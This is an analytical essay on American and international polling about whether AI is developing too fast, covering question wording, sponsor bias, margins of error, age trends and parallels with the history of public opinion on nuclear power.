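# How public attitudes to the pace of AI development are likely to evolve

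## What does it mean to want AI developed more slowly, and how do polls measure it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work once thought to need a human mind, such as writing, programming or diagnosing disease. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make the most capable systems and release stronger ones every few months. Public interest in the pace of AI development rose after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and pollsters have asked about it ever since. Americans usually tell them that AI is moving too fast, but it is much less clear what people who say this want done about it. How long they keep saying it probably depends on what they mean, since a settled demand for a pause and a vague unease will change differently over time.

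### Mood, pace, policy and salience

Accounts of AI polling often confuse four things: mood, judgement of pace, support for a policy, and salience. A mood is a general feeling about the technology, such as concern or excitement. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans for *The Economist* in May 2026, 51% said they were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 25% said they were optimistic. A judgement of pace is an answer to the pace question, which asks whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. In the same poll, 71% said too fast. Support for a policy means backing something a government or company could do, such as a safety rule, a pause or a ban. Salience is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Pollsters usually measure it with the most-important-problem question, an open question that asks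 people to name the country's main problem, and few Americans name AI.

Pessimism about AI and the view that it is moving too fast overlap less than one might expect. If 71% think AI is moving too fast and only 51% are pessimistic, then at least a fifth of the sample held the first view without the second. The two attitudes can also vary with age in opposite directions. In YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 64% of adults under 30 and 79% of those 65 and older thought AI was moving too fast, yet the younger group was more worried that AI would take jobs they and their families depend on. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction, and *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what people think about AI, what they feel about it and what they do.

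Salience is the easiest of the four to mistake for something else. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Voters can make that prediction about politics while caring very little about AI themselves.

### Four questions side by side

Four American polls report figures between 64% and 80%, but they measure different things. YouGov's 71% comes from a plain question about pace. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77% favoured slower AI in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, which the news outlet runs with the polling firm Harris. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% favoured keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. That figure comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies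 Project (SCSP), a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 64% support for an "immediate pause". It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and uses a survey carried out by the firm Bryson Gillette.

In the table, quotation marks enclose the pollsters' own words; the rest follows the published summaries.

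| Poll and sponsor | What respondents answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for *The Economist*, May 2026 | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | Too fast 71%, right pace 27%, too slowly 2% |
| Harris with Axios, May 2025 | Companies should go slowly and get AI right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later; or go quickly for the sake of breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes | Slowly 77%, quickly 23% |
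| Gallup with SCSP, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly; or put speed first, even if that means fewer rules | Keep rules 80%, speed 9%, unsure 11% |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Support or oppose: "Immediate pause until safety is proven" | Support 64% |

The Axios Harris question had no middle option, so people content with the present speed, 27% in the YouGov poll, still had to pick a side. It also paired slow development with a good outcome (AI that is right the first time) and fast development with a bad one. Part of the 77% therefore reflects a preference for careful work over careless work, which hardly anyone would reject. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* loses this distinction in its headline, which presents the result as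 a judgement of pace even though neither option offered that.

Gallup's item is a trade-off question, one that makes respondents weigh the pace of AI development against something else they value. It presents slower development as a consequence of keeping rules. A person who thinks the present pace is fine can still choose the rules, and "keeping" rules sounds like leaving things as they are. Gallup did not explore which rules people had in mind. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a large share wanted both rules and an American lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* similarly reports that, among 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep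 America's lead.

Respondents rated the pause and the other approaches separately, so they could support more than one. 64% supported a pause and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. These figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of the sample must have supported both. These people may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. It seems at least as likely that many of them were expressing the same general caution in both answers, in which case the 64% is weak evidence of support for a pause in particular.

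How much the alternative matters is plain from two questions that the AI Policy Institute put to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Both offered a temporary ban, under which building AI more powerful than today's "would be made illegal for the time being", until research had proved it safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the results:

- Against "no regulation", 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.
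- Against "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety and security measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails.

Support for a ban depended on the alternative voters were offered. In one pairing 63% preferred the ban and in the other 21% did, so campaigners and opponents could each truthfully cite a figure that helped their case. The alternative in the second pairing was a set of guardrails that would have prevented AI from helping to make bioweapons and from escaping human control. These were meant to achieve much of what a ban is for, without its most obvious drawback. Most of the support for the ban therefore seems to reflect a wish for some kind of action, not for a ban in particular.

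### What a sponsor can do to a question

A sponsor can influence what a poll appears to show without falsifying anything. As the polling firm Langer Research Associates puts it, "you get what you ask". The sponsor decides which questions go in, what respondents read beforehand, which alternatives they see and which result goes in the headline.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI training runs, had an evident interest in asking about a pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the descriptions that respondents read first. In one, they read that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", and that while proponents saw enormous benefits, critics warned of "extreme risks". This is a fair account of the dispute, but most people do not ordinarily have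 it in mind. The institute's summary reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but the option those respondents chose was development "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counts 17% as "bought in" to expert-level AI by adding those who would leave development to normal business processes, an option that seems at least as close to the status quo.

An AI company could have commissioned the same survey and emphasized a different result: 83% of adults rated curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. A company might also prefer questions that weigh slower development against delayed medicines or a Chinese lead, while a safety group might prefer questions that weigh it against slightly lower corporate profits.

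The AI Policy Institute attached counterarguments to most of its policy questions, which is good practice, but it was less careful in reporting party differences. Its report gives the widest partisan gap in the study (the difference in percentage points between supporters of the two parties) as 11 points, on export controls. Yet in its own topline results, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. Exact wording and full results are more useful than any sponsor's summary, and sponsors that publish them deserve credit for letting readers check.

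### Weak opinions, agreement and "don't know"

Many people have no settled view on how fast AI should develop. Bryson Gillette found that only about half of American adults had thought with any frequency about AI's long-term effects. The others still answer poll questions, but they base their answers on whatever comes to mind, which may be the wording of the question or recent news.

People can change opinions of this kind without much reflection. A salience shock is a sudden event, such as an accident or a striking product launch, that draws public attention to an issue. An elite cue is a signal from a prominent figure, such as a politician, expert or company leader, that people use to form their own view.

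Weak opinions also leave room for agreement bias, the tendency to say "agree" or "yes" to whatever statement an interviewer offers. YouGov notes the argument that this effect is strongest among people who know little about a topic or have no firm view of it. According to *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly gave respondents opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions and found that agreement bias raised the apparent share believing some conspiracy theories by more than 50%.

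This bias appears in polling on AI. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, by the Sentience Institute, a research group, reports that 71% of Americans in 2023 supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the institute asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it. The two figures add up to 108%, which would be impossible if everyone held a firm opinion and answered consistently. If everyone had to take a side, 37% opposition would imply 63% support. Averaging that with the 71% puts real support at about 67%, so the bias was far too small to overturn the majority.

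This is a reason for caution about the AI Policy Institute's agree-or-disagree items, such as the 82% who agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But the bias has limits, because people do reject statements that strike them as extreme. YouGov also asked Americans whether they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth will die. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed.

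Poll results also depend on whether "don't know" is an option. YouGov's May 2026 pace question didn't offer it. Three weeks later the firm asked, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and included "don't know", which 12% chose. "Too quickly" got 65%, compared with 71% in May, and "about the right pace" got 22%, compared with 27%. It looks as though people who are unsure divide fairly evenly between these two answers when they have to choose, so both May figures include some people with no real view.

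### Margins, panels and trends

A poll of a thousand or so people differs from the whole population partly by chance, and the margin of error measures how large that chance difference is likely to be. For a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of people interviewed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July, which gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points. But pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting widens the margin, as a smaller sample would. Annenberg reports a "design effect" of 1.67 from weighting, which multiplies the margin by √1.67, or about 1.29, and raises it to roughly 3.5 points. Bryson Gillette reports ±2.2 points for its 2,000 interviews, which is the formula's result without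 any adjustment for weighting. The firm weighted its sample too, so the true margin must be wider.

Margins of error are even wider for subgroups of a sample. The AI Policy Institute's survey included about 339 Republicans. If weighting affects them as much as the full sample, the margin on their answers is about 7 points, and the gap between two groups of that size could reach 10 points by chance. So a single poll of a thousand people can't reliably detect a small partisan split.

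The formula assumes that the pollster picked people at random. A probability panel, such as Gallup's or the Pew Research Center's, comes close because the pollster recruits members by random sampling. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, often people who signed up online to take surveys for small rewards. YouGov (2026) and the AI Policy Institute both use opt-in panels. Harris expresses the precision of its online polls as a "credible interval", which Axios (2025) gives as ±2.5 points. Any such figure for a sample of volunteers holds only if weighting has made them resemble everyone else. This is a worry for polls about AI, because people who answer surveys online may be unusually comfortable with technology.

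On the pace question, this seems to matter less than wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February probability-panel survey in which 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Among those who gave an opinion, 75% answered "too quickly". The same calculation gives 74% for YouGov's later poll, compared with 71% for the May poll, which had no "don't know" option.

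That comparison also shows how changes to a poll can create an apparent trend. The fall from 71% in mid-May to 65% at the start of June is slightly more than sampling error would usually explain, since two polls with margins of 3.5 points each have a margin of about 5 points on the difference between them. But YouGov had also changed the question, added a "don't know" option and moved the item to just after one about whether AI reasons better than humans. YouGov called the May item only "a similar question". Pew Research Center advises keeping the same wording and a similar place in the questionnaire when measuring change. Keeping to one pollster also helps, because firms differ in how they recruit and weight respondents.

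Few AI questions meet that standard over many years. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues wrote in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (April 2025) that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. Forecasts must therefore rely partly on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. The choice of cases can determine much of the forecast. Someone who compares AI to the internet will expect a different future for public opinion from someone who compares it to nuclear power.

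## What do people think of AI's pace now, and how has that changed?

In the autumn of 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, while about a quarter were content with the current pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov polled 1,559 adult citizens from its opt-in panel on 25–27 July and found similar results. In that poll, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 24% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Majorities of Democrats and of Republicans in both polls thought AI was going too fast, though the share was smaller among Republicans.

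Few of these people seem to want AI halted. *Will AI harm humans?* (Salvanto, De Pinto and Backus, 2026) sums up the main finding of a CBS News poll, published on 18 September, as a wish to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The public's preference for slowing over stopping, despite this fear, fits the AI Policy Institute's June result, in which most voters chose strict guardrails over a ban.

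The apparent trend in the share of people who say AI is developing too fast depends on whether one counts those who gave no view. Among all respondents, the share looks flat, at 63% in Pew's February poll, 63% in YouGov's July poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. But more than a tenth of respondents in the Pew and YouGov polls gave no view, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll took a position. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares are 75%, 71% and 65%, which looks like a ten-point fall in seven months.

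Differences between the polls' questions probably explain most of that fall. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, and naming the country may have made respondents think of foreign competition. This could be why 8% of them said "too slow", compared with 2% in the other two polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of the same respondents thought competing with China should be a high priority for AI policy.

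Two YouGov polls that asked much the same question allow a fairer comparison. The share saying "too quickly" was 65% at the start of June and 63% in late July, a difference well within sampling error. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) describes a Fox News poll of voters from the beginning of the year, in which six in ten said "too quickly" and one in three said "about the right pace". A majority therefore already held this view in January, and a large swing in either direction during 2026 looks unlikely. By September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was arguing against one, but the national figure still looked much as it had in July.

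Some of this majority may simply be surprised by AI's speed, and that part could shrink as people get used to the technology. But surprise doesn't seem to explain the whole majority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March, 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. More people than that 51% say AI is developing too fast, so some of them must have expected AI to develop at least this fast and disliked it anyway. The size of that group is uncertain because the two figures come from different pollsters.

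### The mood since 2021

Hardly any polls have asked about the pace of AI in the same words for more than a year, so longer trends have to be inferred from questions about how people feel about AI and what harm they expect from it.

The longest-running survey is Pew's, which has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results of all six waves. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly changed since: 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

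Pew writes in its chart of these figures that Americans "have grown more concerned about AI over time". This is true of the five years as a whole, but nearly all of the growth happened between two consecutive waves, in roughly the first eight months after ChatGPT's release. The question's wording had changed slightly before then. According to the published questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026), the 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. This change can't have caused the jump, because the 2022 wave already used the present wording and its results were almost the same as in 2021.

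Attitudes changed more in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, stayed at 31% in 2025, and rose to 39% in 2026. The 2024 figure comes from Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the others from its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Gallup interviewed 5,458 people in 2023, according to Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023), and 5,835 in 2024. With samples of that size, chance would produce a difference of two or three points at most, so sampling error can't account for the nine-point drop.

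In Bentley-Gallup's *Public Desire for Businesses to Speak Out Hits New Low* (2024), Gallup's Stephanie Marken linked the decline in the belief that AI does net harm to growing familiarity with AI. Two years later, 70% of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, but the belief in net harm had returned to its earlier level. Familiarity may still soften some people's views, but it was not enough to keep the national figure down.

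Between 2023 and 2024, Gallup's harm figure fell by nine points while Pew's concern figure fell by one. Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) reports that 37% of Americans felt worried about AI, up from 32% a year earlier, and that more of them felt anxious and scared as well. People may have become less sure that AI was doing net harm without becoming any calmer about it, or Gallup may have happened to ask at an unusually alarmed moment in May 2023. We can't really tell which from these data. By 2026, both Gallup and Pew found Americans about as negative as they had been in 2023, so neither steadily growing hostility nor gradual acceptance fits both series.

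### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Attitudes to AI worsened on several measures over the most recent year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which reaches people by random telephone dialling, asked the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% for their day-to-day lives and from 54% to 64% for education.

Few of the new pessimists seem to have been optimists before. On the day-to-day question, the harm share rose by 11 points, while the good share fell by only 4, from 38% to 34%, and the share giving no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. Similarly, when Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests, the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%, and the share who said "do not represent" rose from 37% to 47%. These are net changes, and some individuals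 will have moved in other directions, but many people who had no view of AI in 2025 seem to have since formed one, usually unfavourable. This matters for a forecast because newly formed opinions may be easier to change than the totals suggest.

Quinnipiac's 55% and Gallup's 39% are compatible because the polls ask different questions. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52% chose that answer and only 9% saw more good. Quinnipiac doesn't offer an equal option, and it asks about people's own daily lives.

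Jobs are where the series agree best:

- Gallup asks about the next ten years. The share expecting fewer American jobs was 75% in 2023 and 2024, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026.
- Pew asks about the next twenty. Its figure rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.
- Quinnipiac sets no time limit, and recorded a rise from 56% to 70% in under a year.

YouGov (2026) is a partial exception. In February, 63% of Americans expected fewer jobs, which was not significantly different from the share the previous September, though five months is a short time.

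People are less worried about their own jobs, but that worry has grown too. Among employed Americans, the share at least somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Only the second change is larger than sampling error. Gallup's harm series has a similar but larger dip and rise, and the similarity makes it a little more likely that Gallup's dip was real.

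Other findings show attitudes improving or holding steady. Just Capital (2026), which has polled the public, investors and company leaders on AI every quarter since autumn 2025, found that public confidence in AI's business and economic benefits had grown by summer 2026. This doesn't contradict the figures on jobs, because someone can expect AI to be good for business but bad for their own prospects. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that confidence in AI was 46% in August 2026, the same as in late 2024, although the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% over that time.

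People are also less negative about AI when asked about its use in science. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% thought scientific and technical uses of AI would improve ordinary people's lives, while 35% thought they would make them worse. Even so, 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Someone who expects both benefits and unintended harm has a fairly good reason to want AI developed more slowly rather than abandoned.

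### Young adults have changed most

In 2024, Americans aged 18 to 29 were among the least hostile to AI. Only 27% told Gallup that it does more harm than good, down from 30% in 2023. That share rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, well above the national average. Pew found the same change among young adults, and a less noticed one among people in late middle age. The table shows the percentage of each age group who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI.

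| Pew wave | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew's national figure for concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but concern rose by 13 points among the under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Any single year's change in one age group could partly reflect chance, but the older group's three consecutive falls are harder to attribute to it.

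Something similar happened in Gallup's data. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of all American adults, so one can estimate how everyone else answered. In 2026, for example, the 47% of young adults who were negative contributed about 9 points to the national 39%, so the other 30 points must have come from about 37% of adults aged 30 and over. The same calculation gives about 43% for 2023, 32% for 2024 and 30% for 2025. Older adults were thus still somewhat less negative in 2026 than in 2023, while young adults were far more negative. Young adults account for only about 2 of the 8 points in the latest national rise, because older adults also turned more negative and there are many more of them.

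Many young people must have changed their minds about AI between December 2022 and June 2026, because turnover within the age group can't explain the whole trend. The share of Pew's 18-to-29 group who were more concerned than excited rose from 29% to 55%. Over that period, a little under a third of the group would have been replaced as some people turned 30 and others turned 18. Even if every newcomer had been more concerned than excited, and the rest had stayed at 29%, the total would have reached only about 50%.

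Fears about jobs and distrust of business seem the most likely reasons. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s telling Gallup that AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), the information systems professor Marco Marabelli suggests that students and young professionals fear employers will replace them with AI, and adds that young people care more about the electricity and water that data centres consume. His explanation is an informed guess that the survey did not test.

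Polls give mixed support to the common claim that young people are the most pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z (born from 1997 on) expected fewer opportunities, compared with 70% of all adults. But Gallup found slightly less pessimism among under-30s (75%) than nationally (79%), Pew found them level with people aged 30 to 64, and CBS News (2026) found in May that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to foresee job losses. The polls do consistently show that young adults' expectations have worsened quickly.

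Young adults are more pessimistic about AI than older adults, but so far they are less likely to say it is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. On YouGov's question about pace, the share answering "too fast" was 15 points higher among the oldest adults than among the youngest. Perhaps many young people object less to the speed of AI than to what employers will do with it. If so, their growing pessimism may raise support for protecting jobs without adding much to support for slowing AI down. If instead their views on pace are changing in the same direction as their mood, but later, the "too fast" majority could still grow.

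### Britain, Europe and Asia

British opinion looks more evenly divided. Ipsos' *The application of science*, a chapter of the 2025 Public Attitudes to Science survey, reports that 33% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks and 36% thought the reverse. Ipsos asked only people who felt at least slightly informed about AI. Men and graduates were more likely both to feel informed and to stress the benefits, so the whole population is probably a little more negative than the people asked. Ipsos can't compare its AI results with earlier surveys because the wording changed.

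In the same survey, 42% agreed in 2025 that science and technology develop too fast for government to control them properly, and 22% disagreed. Roughly the same proportion has agreed in every survey since 2000. A large minority of the British public therefore held this view long before chatbots, and that minority hasn't noticeably grown since they arrived. Agreement was higher among people with close connections to science (49%) than among those with few (35%), so lack of knowledge isn't the cause. If Americans are similar, some of the "too fast" majority reflects a long-standing attitude to technology that would probably outlast any particular AI product. However, the share of Britons confident that scientists have thoroughly considered the risks of new technologies fell from 69% in 2019 to 55% in 2025.

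The widest differences are between Asia and the English-speaking countries. In 2024, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries for its AI Monitor whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos runs the survey online and warns that its samples in countries such as China, India and Indonesia are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Such people are the most likely to gain from AI, so agreement across the whole population of these countries is probably lower than the published figures.

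If the Chinese sample represents only the best-connected 60% of adults, and nobody in the other 40% agreed, the national figure would be about 50%, still above the American one. The sample would have to be even narrower than that to explain the whole gap. South Korea is a useful check, because nearly everyone there is online and Pew interviews a random sample by telephone. In Pew's 25-country survey of spring 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Americans and Italians. So Asia's more positive attitude to AI is at least partly real. India is harder to judge, because only 14% of Indians in that survey had heard or read a lot about AI, and we can learn little about the rest from an online panel.

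Other explanations are plausible but harder to test. People whose countries grew rich quickly alongside new technology may expect AI to help them too. The Ipsos item also measures agreement with a favourable statement, and the tendency to agree varies between countries. More importantly for a forecast, neither survey measured attitudes to pace, and a Chinese or Korean respondent who likes AI might still want it developed more slowly.

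### The series side by side

Each row below follows one pollster and one question. The levels are not comparable between rows, but the directions are.

| Series | Dates | What it asks | Readings | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 2026 | Is AI technology in the U.S. developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64% | Single reading |
| Pew Research Center, pace | February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63% | Single reading |
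| YouGov, pace | June and July 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 65%, 63% | Flat |
| Pew Research Center, mood | 2021 to 2026, six waves | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned 37%, 38%, 52%, 51%, 50%, 52% | Jump by 2023, then flat |
| Gallup with Bentley, harm | 2023 to 2026, yearly | Does AI do more harm than good, more good, or equal amounts? | More harm 40%, 31%, 31%, 39% | Down, then back up |
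| Gallup with Bentley, ages 18–29 | 2023 to 2026, yearly | Same question | More harm 30%, 27%, 36%, 47% | Up since 2024 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, harm | April 2025, March 2026 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | More harm 44%, 55% | Up |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, jobs | April 2025, March 2026 | Will AI decrease or increase job opportunities, or make little difference? | Decrease 56%, 70% | Up |
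| Rutgers | Late 2024, August 2026 | Confidence in AI | 46%, 46% | Flat |
| Ipsos, Britain | 2000 to 2025 | Does science develop too fast for government to control it properly? | Agree 42% in 2025 | Roughly flat |

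## Does early enthusiasm for a technology last?

Polls on older technologies go back much further than those on AI, so they can show how long public enthusiasm can last. Nuclear power and internet companies both started out popular in the United States and later lost much of their support. Nuclear power has since regained most of it, but internet companies have not.

### How support for nuclear power fell

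American utilities began generating nuclear electricity in the late 1950s, and most of the public approved. Before 1977 or 1978, surveys consistently put support at 70 to 80%, according to de Kirby and Nordhaus's *Nuclear Cognition*, a research review whose authors favour nuclear power. But HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 Cambridge Reports poll in which only 48% favoured building more nuclear plants and 31% opposed it, leaving about a fifth with no view.

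The table tracks answers to questions about building more plants. Some polls had many more undecided respondents than others, so the last column counts only those who took a side.

| Date | Poll | Result | In favour, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Harris | Three to one in favour | About 75% |
| 1976 | Cambridge Reports | 48% for, 31% against | 61% |
| October 1978 | Harris | Two to one in favour | About 67% |
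| March 1999 | National poll | 26% for, 60% against | 30% |
| 2020 | Pew Research Center | 43% for | At least 43% |
| 2025 | Pew Research Center | 59% for | At least 59% |

Different firms ran these polls and worded their questions differently, so only the large changes mean much. Among people with a view, support fell from roughly two-thirds or three-quarters to under a third, then rose back above half.

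Support for nuclear power began to fall before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The Harris figures come from Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which also reports that in October 1978, 56% of Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their community and 35% favoured it. In earlier years, Harris had found more support than opposition. The 1999 figures come from the sociologist Eugene Rosa. His *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* dates firm majority opposition to the years after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, about a decade after the Harris high point.

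People have usually supported existing nuclear plants more than new ones. In 1994, 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy to provide electricity and 37% opposed it, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* By 2001 they were evenly divided on that question, but 63% opposed a plant in their own area that year (Gallup, 2026). Asking about the pace of AI development is more like asking about new plants, because it concerns what should come next, so someone who is happy with today's AI tools may still answer "too fast".

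Europeans seem to have become more hostile to nuclear power than Americans did. Rosa noted around 2000 that Germany and Sweden were considering giving it up, and named France as one of the few countries where the industry wasn't deadlocked. In a 2005 survey of 18 countries that de Kirby and Nordhaus cite, only South Koreans were more favourable than Americans. The American figures therefore probably understate how unpopular nuclear power became elsewhere.

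### Why it fell without an accident

The cost of building reactors rose, and the industry did not deliver the cheap electricity it had promised. De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that the benefits people see in nuclear power predict their support better than the risks they see, and that support rises when energy seems scarce. If so, cheap oil in the 1980s would have weakened the case for expensive reactors. This helps explain the low support of the late 1980s, when some polls put it below 40%. Cheap oil can't explain the decline before October 1978, because oil was still expensive then.

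Organised opposition fits the timing better. Environmentalists began objecting in the 1960s, at first because power stations warmed the streams that cooled them and later because of radioactive waste, as IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* recounts. More people seem to have accepted their arguments than shared their aims. Even in the months after Three Mile Island, no more than 20% of respondents in any poll that Resources reviewed wanted to close every plant for good.

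News coverage changed too. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied the frames, or central ideas, that American media used to explain nuclear power after 1945. In the early decades, nearly all coverage framed it as progress. By the late 1970s, there were several competing frames, including nuclear power as a technology that nobody could control, as the business of unaccountable companies, and as a bad investment. A person whom Harris interviewed in 1978 could therefore draw on reasons for opposition that few people would have thought of in 1958. It is hard to tell how much the new frames changed public opinion, since journalists were also responding to protests and rising costs that the public could see for itself.

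Distrust of institutions seems to be the explanation most relevant to AI. *Nuclear reactions*, a journal article on public attitudes, described trust in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island as at an all-time low. Rosa blamed the industry's misleading claims about safety, cost and waste, and growing mistrust of the bodies in charge, such as the Department of Energy. But low trust does not keep a technology unpopular for ever. Saad (2026) reports in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that Americans' average confidence in national institutions has been below 30% for five years running. Support for nuclear power rose strongly over much the same period.

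The share of Americans who thought nuclear power stations extremely or very dangerous to the environment rose from 40% in 1993 to 56% in 2018, according to the National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology*, part of a regular statistical report. Ratings of genetically modified crops and of pollution moved in parallel. The foundation infers that people were partly expressing a general level of concern about technological risks. AI could also gain or lose support through changes in public mood that have little to do with what AI companies do.

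The 1979 polls also closely parallel today's results on banning AI. Between 67% and 75% of Americans approved of a temporary moratorium on new nuclear plants until safety questions had been answered. But only 21% to 26% objected to the government licensing more plants if it insisted on better safety standards. Resources calculates that the wording of the safety assurance alone could shift opposition by 40 percentage points. Support for an AI ban in 2026 shifted by about as much depending on the alternative offered. Most polls in that period of the nuclear debate also found that more people supported building further plants than opposed it. A large majority can therefore favor a conditional pause while a majority or near-majority supports the technology itself.

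### The recovery of the 2020s

Support for using nuclear energy reached 62% in 2010, the highest in Gallup's series. In 2016 a majority opposed it, the only time this has happened in the series. Support then rose from 49% in 2019 to 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that the share of Democrats in favour of more plants rose by 15 points in five years and the share of Republicans by 16. When Gallup asked in March 2026 which energy sources the country should emphasise more, 46% named nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019.

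The highest figures come from a specialist pollster, Bisconti Research. Its *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found 72% in favour and 28% opposed, whereas opinion was about evenly split four decades earlier. Support reached 77% in its 2026 survey (Bisconti Research, 2026). All of Bisconti's respondents took a side, while a few of Gallup's did not. Excluding those few would raise Gallup's 2025 figure only from 61% to 64%, so most of the difference from Bisconti's 72% must have another cause, perhaps the sample or the preceding questions. Support has risen in both series, which matters more for a forecast than its exact level.

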